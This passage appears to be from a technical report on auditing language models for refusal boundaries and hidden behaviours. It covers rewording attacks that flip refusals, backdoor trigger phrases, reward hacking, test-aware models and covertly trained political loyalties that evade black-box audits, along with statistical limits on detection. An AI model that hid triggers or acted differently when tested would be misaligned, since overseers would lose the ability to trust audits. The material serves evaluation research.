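Rewording a prompt is one of the easiest ways to add a second strategy. Heverin (2026) tried this in *Prompt Injection Evaluations* on two older OpenAI models, starting with 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. The prompts asked for things like ransom notes for malicious software or programs that record keystrokes. Heverin reworded each one 25 times, using five techniques: giving the model a role, changing the scope of the request, adding limits, making it hypothetical and making it more abstract.

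Over 3,274 runs, GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded prompts and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But at least one rewording drew partial or full compliance for 27.7% of the original prompts with GPT-4o and 31.8% with GPT-4.1.

These figures imply that the flips were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every prompt had been equally fragile, 25 rewordings of each would have flipped about two-thirds of GPT-4o's prompts and three-quarters of GPT-4.1's. On average, the fragile prompts flipped on about four of their 25 rewordings, so an auditor who tried one rewording of each would have missed most of them.

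The content of a request mattered more than how it was reworded. Requests for ransomware text flipped 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never flipped. But the ransomware rates may be based on very little data. They match four and six flips out of 25, so a single original prompt could have produced both figures.

A flip in this study is a reason to test the boundary further, but doesn't by itself show that the boundary fails. Heverin ran each rewording once, and Larsen's repeated runs show that a verdict can change with no rewording. Two of the five techniques also reduce what is being requested, for example from working details to a high-level description. A model that refuses the details but gives the description may have its boundary in the right place. To show that a region around a refused prompt isn't clear, an auditor would need to repeat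 the successful rewording and check that the request is still the same.

### A case where all three conditions hold and the boundary is wrong

For example, an auditor might test a model that should refuse harmful requests, using a scale that grades requests from 1 (harmless) to 7 (extremely harmful). The auditor's set of strategies, S, contains direct requests, paraphrases and long conversations that build up to the request. With each strategy, the auditor looks for the level at which the model refuses half the time. The results are 3.5, 3.6 and 3.4, respectively.

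The largest gap is 0.2, below the auditor's ε of 0.3, so the strategies agree. This tolerance is reasonable if the refusal rate climbs from 0 to 1 over about one level and each strategy uses forty replies near the crossing. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 0.08 levels, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.11. If two strategies had the same true boundary, their estimates would be more than 0.3 levels apart less than 1% of the time. With ε at 0.1, the paraphrases and the long conversations would disagree, so the auditor has to choose ε before seeing the results.

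The crossings recur on fresh samples, and no strategy finds a prompt above level 4 that gets the model to comply at least half the time. The auditor reports that the model does not comply at levels 5 to 7.

The model also has a hidden trigger, a rare phrase in the prompt that makes it comply at every level. None of the three strategies produces the phrase, so all three conditions hold even though the report is wrong. Reading token probabilities on the same prompts may not help, because without the phrase the model can assign a high probability to refusal.

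Now the auditor adds a fourth strategy, which uses access to the training data. The auditor searches the data for unusual phrases that appear alongside harmful answers, finds this one, and sends it to the unmodified model with a level 7 request. The model complies every time, which breaks the third condition.

| Strategy | Handles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Prompts | Boundary at 3.5 |
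| Paraphrases | Prompts | Boundary at 3.6 |
| Long conversations | Prompts over many turns | Boundary at 3.4 |
| Search of the training data | Training data and prompts | Compliance at every level when the phrase is present |

The auditor can correct the report by declaring levels 5 to 7 clear only for prompts without the phrase. All four strategies are consistent with that claim, but a fifth might find a second phrase. A boundary is therefore access-robust only relative to S. Adding a strategy to S can show that a reported boundary doesn't hold, but it can't make a boundary that has already failed access-robust.

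### Why agreement between methods is evidence

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of personality and intelligence. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two measurements of a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible. The paper treats the two as regions on a continuum, because methods can be more or less independent. Resampling the same prompts is at the reliability end, and comparing a search by prompts with a search of the training data is much closer to the validity end.

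In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a judge based on Anthropic's Opus model scored replies. When it judged the same reply again, its verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement between different judges was lower. An auditor who checked only whether the Opus judge repeated its own verdicts would have overestimated how far to trust them.

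Methods can also agree for the wrong reason. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1937 study that measured animals' hunger and thirst with both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger and thirst scores from the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as high as the correlation between the wheel's scores on a test and a retest. Hunger scores from the wheel and the box correlated at only 0.48. Much of what the wheel measured was evidently specific to the wheel.

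Campbell and Fiske require at least two traits as well as two methods. Measurements of one trait by different methods should agree more closely than measurements of different traits by one method. An auditor can apply this check by running the same strategies on a second behaviour whose boundary should be somewhere else. For example, a model should refuse harmful requests more often than requests that only sound alarming, such as "kill a Python process". If every strategy puts both boundaries in the same place, the strategies may be detecting the model's reaction to alarming words.

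Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, apply this approach to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks meant to measure refusal often correlated weakly with each other, and some of the correlations were near or below zero. Across benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When the analysis divided scoring formats only into scoring by a language model and everything else, the format's coefficient rose to 0.526 and the subject's effect disappeared.

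This is a warning for condition two, since three strategies that use the same language model as judge could agree because of the judge. Disagreement is also ambiguous. Desai and colleagues do not take the weak correlations as proof that the benchmarks are poor, because a concept like refusal may have several dimensions. Likewise, direct requests and long conversations could give different boundaries because the model actually treats them differently. The auditor should then report both boundaries and the kind of input each applies to.

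Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives a simple argument for using several methods. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p₀, and one success is enough, the probability that they all fail is

p₀^m

For the third condition, this means that three independent strategies that each miss a hidden region 20% of the time will all miss it only 0.8% of the time. This figure holds only if their misses are independent. If half of each strategy's misses come from a blind spot common to all three, then 10% of the time none of them can find the region, and the chance that all three miss it rises to about 10.1%. Adding more strategies with the same blind spot cannot bring that chance below 10%.

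### When methods share a blind spot

Wimsatt calls the result of such a mistake illusory robustness, and illustrates it with a dispute in biology. Twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others, almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then found that group selection had a strong effect on laboratory populations of flour beetles. He went back to the models and identified five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so auditors with different views may still share the same assumptions.

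In the toy case, the shared assumption is that a model's response to ordinary wording shows how it will respond to any wording. Other assumptions are easier to overlook, such as that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that recognises tests might refuse under every strategy in S but comply with real users.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, object to the idea that agreement between models is evidence. They were responding to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, divides their argument into three cases. If a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. If the scientist knows that all the models are false, or doesn't know whether any is true, the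 models' agreement proves nothing. The first case is rare, since people compare models because they suspect all of them are wrong.

Orzack and Sober also complained that Levins offered confirmation without observation. That complaint doesn't apply to an audit, where each strategy tests the real system, but the logical point still does. Three strategies that each give an incomplete picture can agree on a false conclusion, as they do in the toy case.

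In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replies that a model is rarely just true or false. Each model has a core, C, that it shares with the others, and a part of its own, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C combined with each V implies a result R, and the Vs cover every admissible alternative, then C alone implies R. If the Vs cover only some of the alternatives, confidence in R depends on how much of the range they cover. In an audit, C is the model under test, each V is what one strategy contributes, such as a style of wording or a length of conversation, and R is a boundary near 3.5. The toy case goes wrong because no V includes the rare phrase.

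Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models, but thinks it overlooks what scientists do after finding that models agree. His example is a family of predator-prey models. The simplest predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever, but this prediction fails when the model includes a limit on the number of prey. Another prediction still holds after that change and others: a pesticide that kills both species will increase the ratio of prey to predators. Scientists then look for the structure that all the models share and state the result conditionally, in the form "if this structure is present and nothing else interferes, this will follow". After further tests, they may replace "nothing else interferes" with a list of specific exceptions.

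An auditor can report a boundary in the same form. "The model refuses above level 4" becomes "the model refuses above level 4 in direct requests, paraphrases and long conversations, unless the prompt contains this phrase". Readers can judge such a claim only if they know which strategies the auditor used. Similarly, Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditor's access and methods. The auditor should publish S before the search begins, because a boundary that fails with four strategies may pass once the auditor quietly drops one.

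## How well can queries alone locate a boundary?

An auditor who can only query the model can locate a boundary with few queries once they have a prompt on each side of it. Finding those two prompts can be much harder, particularly if the behaviour changes only when a hidden trigger is present.

### Bisecting a path

Suppose an auditor has one prompt that the model answers and another that it refuses. The auditor writes a path of small edits that turns the first into the second, with each prompt a near neighbour of the next, and compares the middle prompt's refusal rate with τ. If the rate is at least τ, the first half of the path contains a crossing. Otherwise, the second half does. The auditor keeps that half and repeats the process until only two neighbouring prompts remain. Each comparison halves the path, so 1,024 edits take 10 comparisons.

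Because replies vary, each comparison takes many samples. Let g be the gap between the true refusal rate p and τ, and let p̂ be the rate among n sampled replies. The comparison can go wrong only if p̂ is off by at least g, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ g) ≤ 2e^(−2ng²)

For g = 0.1 and n = 300, the chance of error in one comparison is at most about 0.005. Over ten comparisons, the chance of any error is at most about 5%, so 3,000 queries give 95% confidence overall. The auditor doesn't know the gaps in advance, so choosing 300 samples means accepting that comparisons may go wrong for prompts within 0.1 of τ.

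The number of queries needed grows as the inverse square of the gap. A gap of 0.05 takes 12,000 queries and a gap of 0.01 takes 300,000. Near a sharp boundary, where the rates might be 0.1 and 0.9, the gap is 0.4 and 190 queries are enough. The length of the path matters much less. At a gap of 0.1, a path of a million edits needs only 20 comparisons and about 6,700 queries.

It is wasteful to settle each comparison before moving to the next. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give a method that moves after every reply. It starts with equal weight on every step of the path and samples one reply at the point that splits the weight in half. With τ at 0.5 and a tolerance ε of 0.1, it then multiplies the weight on the side that the reply favours by 1.2 and the weight on the other side by 0.8. For a path of N steps and a small ε, the number of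 samples is roughly

(2τ(1 − τ)/ε²) · ln N

plus smaller terms. The main term comes to about 345 for 1,024 steps, and Gretta and Price prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. But the smaller terms matter on short paths. In their experiments at ε = 0.1, the method beat plain repetition from about 1,000 steps upwards, and used 2.3 times fewer samples at a billion steps, so an auditor with 1,024 edits shouldn't expect to save much.

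The method also guarantees less than the definition of a behavioural boundary requires. It returns a step where the refusal rate comes within ε of τ, but the rate may not cross τ there. For example, a step from 0.42 to 0.45 doesn't cross 0.5. The method also assumes the rate never falls along the path.

Plain bisection finds a crossing even if the rate does fall, because the rates at the two ends of the remaining stretch are always on opposite sides of τ, but it finds only one. Suppose the model refuses from step 300 onwards, except at steps 600 to 619, where it complies. The first test, at step 512, gets a refusal, so the search stays in the first half, reports the crossing at step 300, and never tests steps 600 to 619. To be sure of catching a gap of that width, the auditor would have to test every twentieth step, which takes about 51 tests and 15,000 queries instead of 3,000.

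The intermediate prompts are also hard to write, since a half-edited prompt can be nonsense. *DDOR* (2026), a method for explaining why models refuse harmless requests, only deletes text. It adapts delta debugging, a way of shrinking an input that makes a program fail. DDOR splits a refused prompt into two segments and tests shorter versions, keeping any that the model still refuses. If the model refuses none, DDOR tries removing smaller pieces. It ends with a fragment that the model refuses on its own but answers if any single unit is missing. A fragment of six units therefore gives six boundary pairs. Like bisection, the method can miss other boundaries, because the same prompt may contain a second fragment that would also cause a refusal.

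### Learning the shape of a boundary

An auditor may want to know how a boundary depends on several features of a prompt, such as the harm in the request and the length of the conversation. Statisticians call a version of this problem level set estimation. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) defines it as classifying every point by whether an unknown function is above or below a threshold, using as few queries as possible. In an audit, the function is p and the threshold is τ.

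The usual approach is to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested point x an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The auditor tests a point, updates the model and chooses the next point. Always testing where the model is least sure of the side doesn't work well, because the search can get stuck at a point whose value is almost exactly τ. A common remedy is the "straddle" score, which also rewards uncertainty about the value itself:

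√β · σ(x) − |μ(x) − τ|

With √β at 2 and τ at 0.5, a well-tested point with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.02 scores 0.04. A less tested point with μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.2 scores 0.2, so the auditor tests that one next. The method in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) draws β at random each round, so the auditor doesn't have to adjust it for the number of rounds or candidate points.

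These methods need every prompt to have numerical coordinates and p to change smoothly between them. According to *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), researchers use Gaussian processes for this purpose when the function is at least continuous and the level set is well defined. The methods are poorly suited to a boundary where one word moves p from 0.02 to 0.98. They are even less suited to finding a hidden trigger, because the Gaussian process will predict normal behaviour there from the normal behaviour of nearby prompts, giving the auditor no reason to search there.

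Other work assumes that the observer sees only a label, not a rate or score. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, studies optimal policies, rules that choose the best action (such as how much stock to order) in each state of a system. The observer can ask which action the policy takes in any state, and tries to reconstruct the boundaries between actions.

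Pokou orders the states and assumes that rewards and transitions are consistent with that order. A boundary between two neighbouring actions then has the form x = b(z), where x is the ordered part of the state and z is the rest. The policy takes one action when x is below b(z) and the other when x is at or above it. The number of boundaries depends on the number of actions, not the number of states.

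As stated, the theorem assumes both that the advantage of a higher action over a lower one never shrinks as x rises and that it never grows. The advantage is therefore constant, so apart from ties, the best action never changes with x and there is no boundary to find. The first assumption is enough to give the ordered policy the proof relies on, so dropping the second should repair the theorem.

In an audit, x might be the level of harm and z the topic. If the model's refusals had this structure, the auditor could bisect on harm separately for each topic and be sure of missing no change in behaviour, because a model that refused at levels 5 and 7 would also have to refuse at level 6. But Pokou's results are about optimal policies. A language model's refusals need not follow the same pattern, and a trigger that makes the model comply at every level of harm violates it.

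### Searching for a prompt on the other side

Bisection can't begin until the auditor has found a prompt that triggers the behaviour. If the behaviour is rare, finding that prompt may take far more queries than the bisection.

One way to search is to make ordinary requests progressively harder for the model. Wang and colleagues start with a plain request and add "skills", such as a role-play frame or a persuasive rebuttal. For harmful requests, they have 875 plain requests and 397 skills, so there are about ten million ways to add three skills to each request. Their program more often picks requests and skills that have already produced prompts near p = 0.5. It tends to use more skills when the model passes easily and fewer when the model usually fails, which resembles a rough bisection on the number of skills.

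Evolutionary search changes prompts over several rounds, using the scores from each round to guide the next. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) uses it to find prompts that draw toxic replies. The program swaps words, adds negations, paraphrases, translates prompts into another language and back, and combines pairs of prompts. A moderation system then scores the replies. This approach suits behaviour that appears gradually. If a model responds only to a complete trigger phrase, the scores can't guide the search towards it, because a prompt with half the phrase scores no better than a prompt with none of it.

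Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train a model to write varied prompts for any behaviour the auditor names, so the auditor doesn't have to start a new search for each one. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of request, because real users are unlikely to type the odd strings that prompt optimisation often finds. A category also describes a region of inputs, which is closer than a single prompt to what an auditor needs to report a boundary.

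*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these searches, publicly catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. For example, one model answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. The black-box search generated and tested prompts in bulk, but the search that evolved prompts towards a behaviour used white-box access. After finding a pattern, the researchers sampled many more replies to estimate how often it occurred, which ranged from about 1% to nearly 100% of the time.

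Searches on this scale also expose mistakes in the judge. At first the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited the error. People then reviewed what the searches had found, and a language model revised the judge's rules until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels.

Even a very large search can find nothing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) notes that Chowdhury and colleagues got Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. But they never got it to lash out at a user in about a million attempts, or to recommend hard drugs in about 920,000. If a million attempts were independent draws from one prompt generator, finding nothing would put the generator's success rate below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. That bound would not apply to prompts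 the generator never produces.

### Automated auditors

Some behaviour appears only over a long conversation or while a model is using tools. Petri can test for this because its auditing model generates a scenario and supplies everything the target receives, including user messages and tool results. A separate judge model scores the transcript, by default from 1 to 10.

Bloom measures how often and how strongly a chosen behaviour appears. Anthropic describes its four stages as understanding, ideation, rollout and judgement. The user supplies a "seed", a file that describes the behaviour and specifies the example transcripts and models to use. Different seeds lead to different scenarios, so a rate from Bloom is hard to interpret without the seed.

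In *Audit tools of the trade*, the auditor's materials made the clearest difference to reward hacking, which here means a coding agent using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. With Grok 4.5 as both auditor and target and no extra material, the average score over 20 audits was 4.8. It fell to 1.3 when the auditor could look at a real codebase for inspiration, and rose to 9.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's work on a related benchmark. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Grok 4.5 as the auditor, again with no extra material, the same target scored 1.7.

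The transcripts probably explain little of the rise, because they came with the benchmark's abstract, which produced most of the effect on its own. When the researchers switched to another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores under the original judging method, though codebases still lowered them in three of four pairings of auditor and target. For the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions, neither transcripts nor codebases had a consistent effect.

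The codebase may have limited the auditor's creativity, in which case the low score reflects a weaker search. Alternatively, the target may cheat less when a task looks realistic, which would make realism one of the inputs that switches the behaviour. An auditor trying to locate a boundary would need to know which explanation is correct.

### How much the auditor already knows

Prior knowledge can matter even more when someone has hidden the behaviour deliberately. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open models of three sizes to covertly favour one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise act as ordinary assistants. At each size, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions and involved that politician, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

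Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. They used five static techniques, each with ten prewritten prompts sampled three times, which gave 30 replies per technique for each model at each level. The techniques included asking the model directly, writing the start of its reply, and letting it write the user's turns as well as its own. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods, also has models write user turns, since these may reveal something the model learned in training to hide when it replies as the assistant. Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level.

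| What the auditor knew | Highest static detection rate | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Little or no difference from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Little or no difference |
| The above, and the condition | 0% | Little or no difference |
| The above, and the person but not the condition | 17% | Little or no difference |
| Both the person and the condition | 33% | Behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, with false alarms |

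The 17% comes from asking one model directly, which produced five detections in 30 replies. Most techniques did worse, even when the auditor knew the person. Across all five techniques, the detection rate at that level was 3% to 6% for the three main models. The zeros are also uncertain, because no detections in 30 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Pooling the techniques for one model gives 150 replies and lowers that limit to about 2%.

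The static tests also set a high standard for detection. In most of them, the auditor asked about the loyalty instead of acting out a conversation that would trigger it, and an admission counted only if it matched the real person, condition and behaviour. This partly explains why knowing the condition didn't help without the person's name.

Given both facts, Petri could simulate the right conversation, but the results were still hard to interpret. In 70% of its audits of the smallest *untrained* model, the replies also looked loyal, because that model sometimes went along with extreme prompts. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the static tests on the middle-sized model with other politicians' names. The detection rate was 18% for the right name and between 4% and 8% for four others. This difference is better evidence of a loyalty than the 18% alone.

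These audits were small, and none was a search on the scale of *WeirdChat*, so the study doesn't show that black-box methods must fail. But a larger search helps only if it includes the right conversation. Almost all the difficulty is in guessing which person and condition to try, because if the behaviour appears 70% of the time with the right combination, three independent tries have a 97% chance of revealing it.

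An auditor could test every combination of person and condition, but 100 people, 20 conditions and 20 audits for each pair would require 40,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger call this brute-force approach prohibitive for even a moderately broad list, and suggest testing the most likely candidates first. The training data could supply some of these candidates. In one test, a language model rated 100 random training conversations from a mix in which 12.5% were planted. Five of the seven it rated most concerning were planted. When about 3% of the mix was planted, one of the three it rated most concerning was planted.

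Bisection doesn't help here, because a list of names has no natural order. An auditor could still make progress if the names of people similar to the right one sometimes set off the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without counterexamples, which are conversations about the wrong person where the correct response is to refuse. That model also favoured other politicians in 19% of test conversations, though the judge may have overcounted. The rate was 9 out of 17 conversations for one politician and 0 out of 11 for another. Those with the highest rates tended to be politically similar to the right one, so an auditor could have followed the rates towards the right name. The main models were trained with counterexamples, which removed nearly all of this evidence.

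## When can no number of queries settle the question?

Without clues of that kind, an auditor looking for a hidden trigger can only keep trying prompts. The number needed depends on how likely each prompt is to set off the trigger. No number of prompts will settle some questions.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose each query has the same small probability ε of showing the behaviour, independently of the others. The chance that m queries all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). To see the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − η, it is therefore enough to send

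m = ln(1/η)/ε

queries. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for ε = 0.001. The auditor needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour and 4,606 for a 99% chance. If ε is one in a million, a 95% chance takes about 3 million queries.

The same formula limits what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. If 100,000 queries don't show the behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3 in 100,000, because a model with that rate would still pass all 100,000 about 5% of the time. Such a model would show the behaviour about 30,000 times in a billion uses. To be 95% confident of no more than one expected case in a billion uses, the auditor would need 3 billion queries without the behaviour, three times the number of uses.

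### When users send different prompts from the auditor

The figure of 30,000 is based on the assumption that users' prompts resemble the auditor's. Srivastava drops this assumption and lets triggers make up at most a fraction ε of test prompts but at least a fraction δ of real ones. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's tests include very little snow, but its owner drives in snow on nearly every trip.

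His first bound applies to a passive auditor, who draws m test prompts at random. The model under test is either safe or unsafe, and the two versions behave identically except on triggers. Each reply has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the unsafe model's average loss on triggers minus its average loss on other prompts. The two models' average losses in real use, called their risks, then differ by at least δL.

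With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, the test prompts include no trigger and the auditor sees the same results from either model. The auditor must then give the same estimate for both, so the two errors add up to at least δL. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least

(δL/2)(1 − ε)^m

Srivastava uses a more general lemma and gets a bound half this size, (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test prompts but one in ten real ones, L is 1, and the safe model has no risk. The unsafe model's risk is then 10%. By the larger bound, an auditor who runs 10,000 tests will misestimate the risk of one of the models by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

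More tests reduce this bound as long as ε is above zero. If the test prompts can never include the trigger, ε is 0 and the bound stays at δL/2, however many tests the auditor runs.

An adaptive auditor chooses each prompt in the light of earlier replies. To show that this need not help, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random. A random function gives every possible prompt a number between 0 and 1, and the prompt is a trigger if its number is below ε. Ordinary replies then give no hint of where the triggers are. Every new prompt has probability ε of being one, however cleverly the auditor chose it, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. Srivastava concludes that the auditor's expected error in the worst case is at least

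(εL/4)(1 − mε)

The argument holds only if users' prompts are so varied that the auditor's queries cover almost none of them. If users sent only fifty different prompts, the auditor could try them all.

This bound contains ε rather than δ because random scattering makes triggers about as common in real use as in tests. The guaranteed error is therefore small in absolute terms, about 2 in 10 million when ε is one in a million, L is 1 and there are 125,000 queries. Over a billion uses, that is still an error of about 220 harmful replies, when the true number is either zero or about 1,000.

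Both bounds describe the worst case, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. Real triggers can leave clues. For example, one of Lamerton and Roger's models also favoured politicians similar to the intended one.

### How much of the white-box advantage comes from the model

Srivastava also proves a more hopeful result for a white-box auditor. This auditor has a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger is active. The probe correctly clears a fraction α₀ of ordinary prompts and correctly flags a fraction α₁ of triggers, and its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. According to the theorem, the auditor can estimate the risk to within ε_R, with probability 1 − η, from

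18 · ln(12/η)/(γ²ε_R²)

samples. This number doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in tests.

But the white-box auditor also receives a sample of real prompts, which the black-box auditors did not have. An auditor who can score the model's replies to these prompts can solve the problem without the probe by averaging the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²) samples are enough. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, averaging takes about 18,400 samples and no access to the model's internals. Srivastava's formula gives about 987,000, even with a perfect probe.

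A probe is more useful when the auditor can't score the replies, for instance because the harm appears only later. If it flags a fraction q of real prompts, the fraction that are triggers is

(q − (1 − α₀))/γ

For example, if α₀ and α₁ are both 0.9 and the probe flags 10.8% of prompts, 1% of prompts are triggers. This works only if the auditor knows the probe's error rates precisely. If the auditor assumes that the probe gives false alarms on 10% of ordinary prompts but the true rate is 11%, the estimate will be 2.2% when the true share of triggers is 1%. Measuring α₁ requires a set of known triggers, which are what the auditor is trying to find.

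The proof also has a mistake. It uses a formula that holds only in special cases to correct the average losses for the probe's errors. In the example above, if triggers always cause harm and other prompts never do, the formula puts the average loss on triggers at 0.09 when it should be 1. The stated sample size is therefore unreliable when triggers are rare.

### Information distance

A more general theory comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. It covers any kind of test, including tests that read or change a network's internals. The auditor wants a certificate for a claim about a system, meaning a rule for asserting the claim that has at most a probability α of doing so if the claim is false. The cost depends on the information distance D*, which is how much evidence one test gives, on average, against the closest system for which the claim is false:

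D*(θ) = max over w of [ inf over θ′ in H of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the real system, and H is the set of systems for which the claim is false, together with any systems at the edge of that set.
- a is one kind of test. It specifies what the auditor sends or sets and what the auditor records.
- wₐ is the share of tests that the auditor devotes to a.
- Pₐ(θ) gives the probability of each result when the auditor runs test a on θ.
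- KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(result) · ln(P(result)/Q(result)). It is the average evidence per test for P over Q when P is true, and it is zero if the two give the same probabilities.
- "inf", or infimum, is the lowest value that the sum reaches or approaches.

For any mix of tests w, the infimum corresponds to the false system that is hardest to distinguish from θ using that mix. The maximum corresponds to the mix that does best against its hardest case.

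He and colleagues prove that if D* is zero, a valid certificate asserts the claim with probability at most α, even though the claim may be true and however much data the auditor collects. If D* is above zero, any certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least

ln(1/α)/D*

tests on average. The reason is that such a certificate asserts the claim with probability 1 under θ and at most α under the closest false system. To separate the two that far, the auditor needs at least ln(1/α) of evidence, or about 3 units at α = 0.05, and each test supplies at most D* on average.

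They also give an adaptive procedure that doesn't require the auditor to know θ in advance. The number of tests it needs approaches this minimum as α shrinks, but is higher at ordinary confidence levels. In a simulation with four candidates, the procedure needed 4.65 times the minimum at an α of about 0.05, while dividing the tests evenly needed 11 times the minimum.

The theory gives the same query counts as before. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that a behaviour's rate is below c, and the true rate is zero. The closest system for which that claim is false has a rate of exactly c, so D* is ln(1/(1 − c)). When c is small, this is about c, and the auditor needs about ln(1/α)/c queries. The theorem assumes that every result has some chance of occurring, which isn't true when the rate is zero, but solving (1 − c)^m ≤ α directly for the number of queries m gives the same answer.

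The cost rises if the behaviour sometimes occurs, even when the claim is still true:

| Claim about the rate | True rate | D* | Minimum average number of queries at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.0010 | About 3,000 |
| Below 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00015 | About 19,500 |
| Below 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.000005 | About 580,000 |
| Exactly zero | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row has no solution because the false systems include models with rates of one in a billion, one in a trillion and so on. However many queries the auditor sends, some of these models would almost certainly pass them all. An auditor can therefore use sampled replies to certify that a behaviour is rarer than some stated rate, but not that it never happens.

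Information distance also shows how to divide the tests. The search for a secret loyalty in the last section had 100 people and 20 conditions, or 2,000 pairs. Suppose the auditor wants to certify that no pair sets off the behaviour 70% of the time or more, and that no pair ever does. The hardest alternative to rule out is a model in which only the least-tested pair sets off the behaviour, and does so 70% of the time. The best plan is therefore to divide the tests evenly, giving each pair a share of 1/2,000. D* is then ln(1/0.3)/2,000, or 0.0006, and the auditor needs at least about 5,000 tests, compared with the 40,000 needed to test every pair twenty times. If the pair that sets off the behaviour isn't on the auditor's list, its share is zero, so D* is also zero and no number of tests on the other pairs can certify that the model has no secret loyalty.

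### Two networks that queries cannot tell apart

Queries can also fail because the claim is about how a system works rather than what it does. He and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks that have the same input-output behaviour.

The first is recurrent, meaning signals travel round in loops. It has four units, each of which reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units make random mistakes and are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is the state of the same unit two steps later. By then, the starting state of each of the other units has reached the output by two routes and cancelled out, because adding two doesn't change whether a number is odd. The input has arrived by three routes, which has the same effect as one.

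The output is therefore a noisy copy of the input. If a unit is right with probability p, its fidelity is 2p − 1, and the fidelities multiply:

0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155

The output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8%.

The second network is a chain with no loops, in which each unit after the first copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time. Its input is unit 1 and its output is unit 3. Each copy has a fidelity of 0.394, so the two copies between input and output have a combined fidelity of 0.394 × 0.394, which is again 0.155. Both networks therefore give the same output probabilities for every input, and D* is zero with these queries for a claim that only the recurrent network satisfies.

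Recording one unit inside the network is enough to tell the chain from the recurrent network. After one step, unit 2 of the chain is a noisy copy of the input, whereas unit 2 of the recurrent network also depends on units 3 and 4. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials when recording a single interior unit and about four when recording all four units.

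The outputs match only at a delay of two steps, so an auditor who could read them after one step or three would see a difference. But He and colleagues prove that, for any given delay, every recurrent network of this kind can be matched by a loop-free network, though the loop-free network may need many more units.

Recording a network's internals can also leave questions open. In a five-unit version with two unrecorded units, recordings of the other three depend only on the product of the unrecorded units' fidelities. Two networks with different unrecorded units but the same product look identical in these recordings, however long the auditor records. Setting one unrecorded unit once tells them apart, so being able to change a network's state can help an auditor more than any amount of extra recording.

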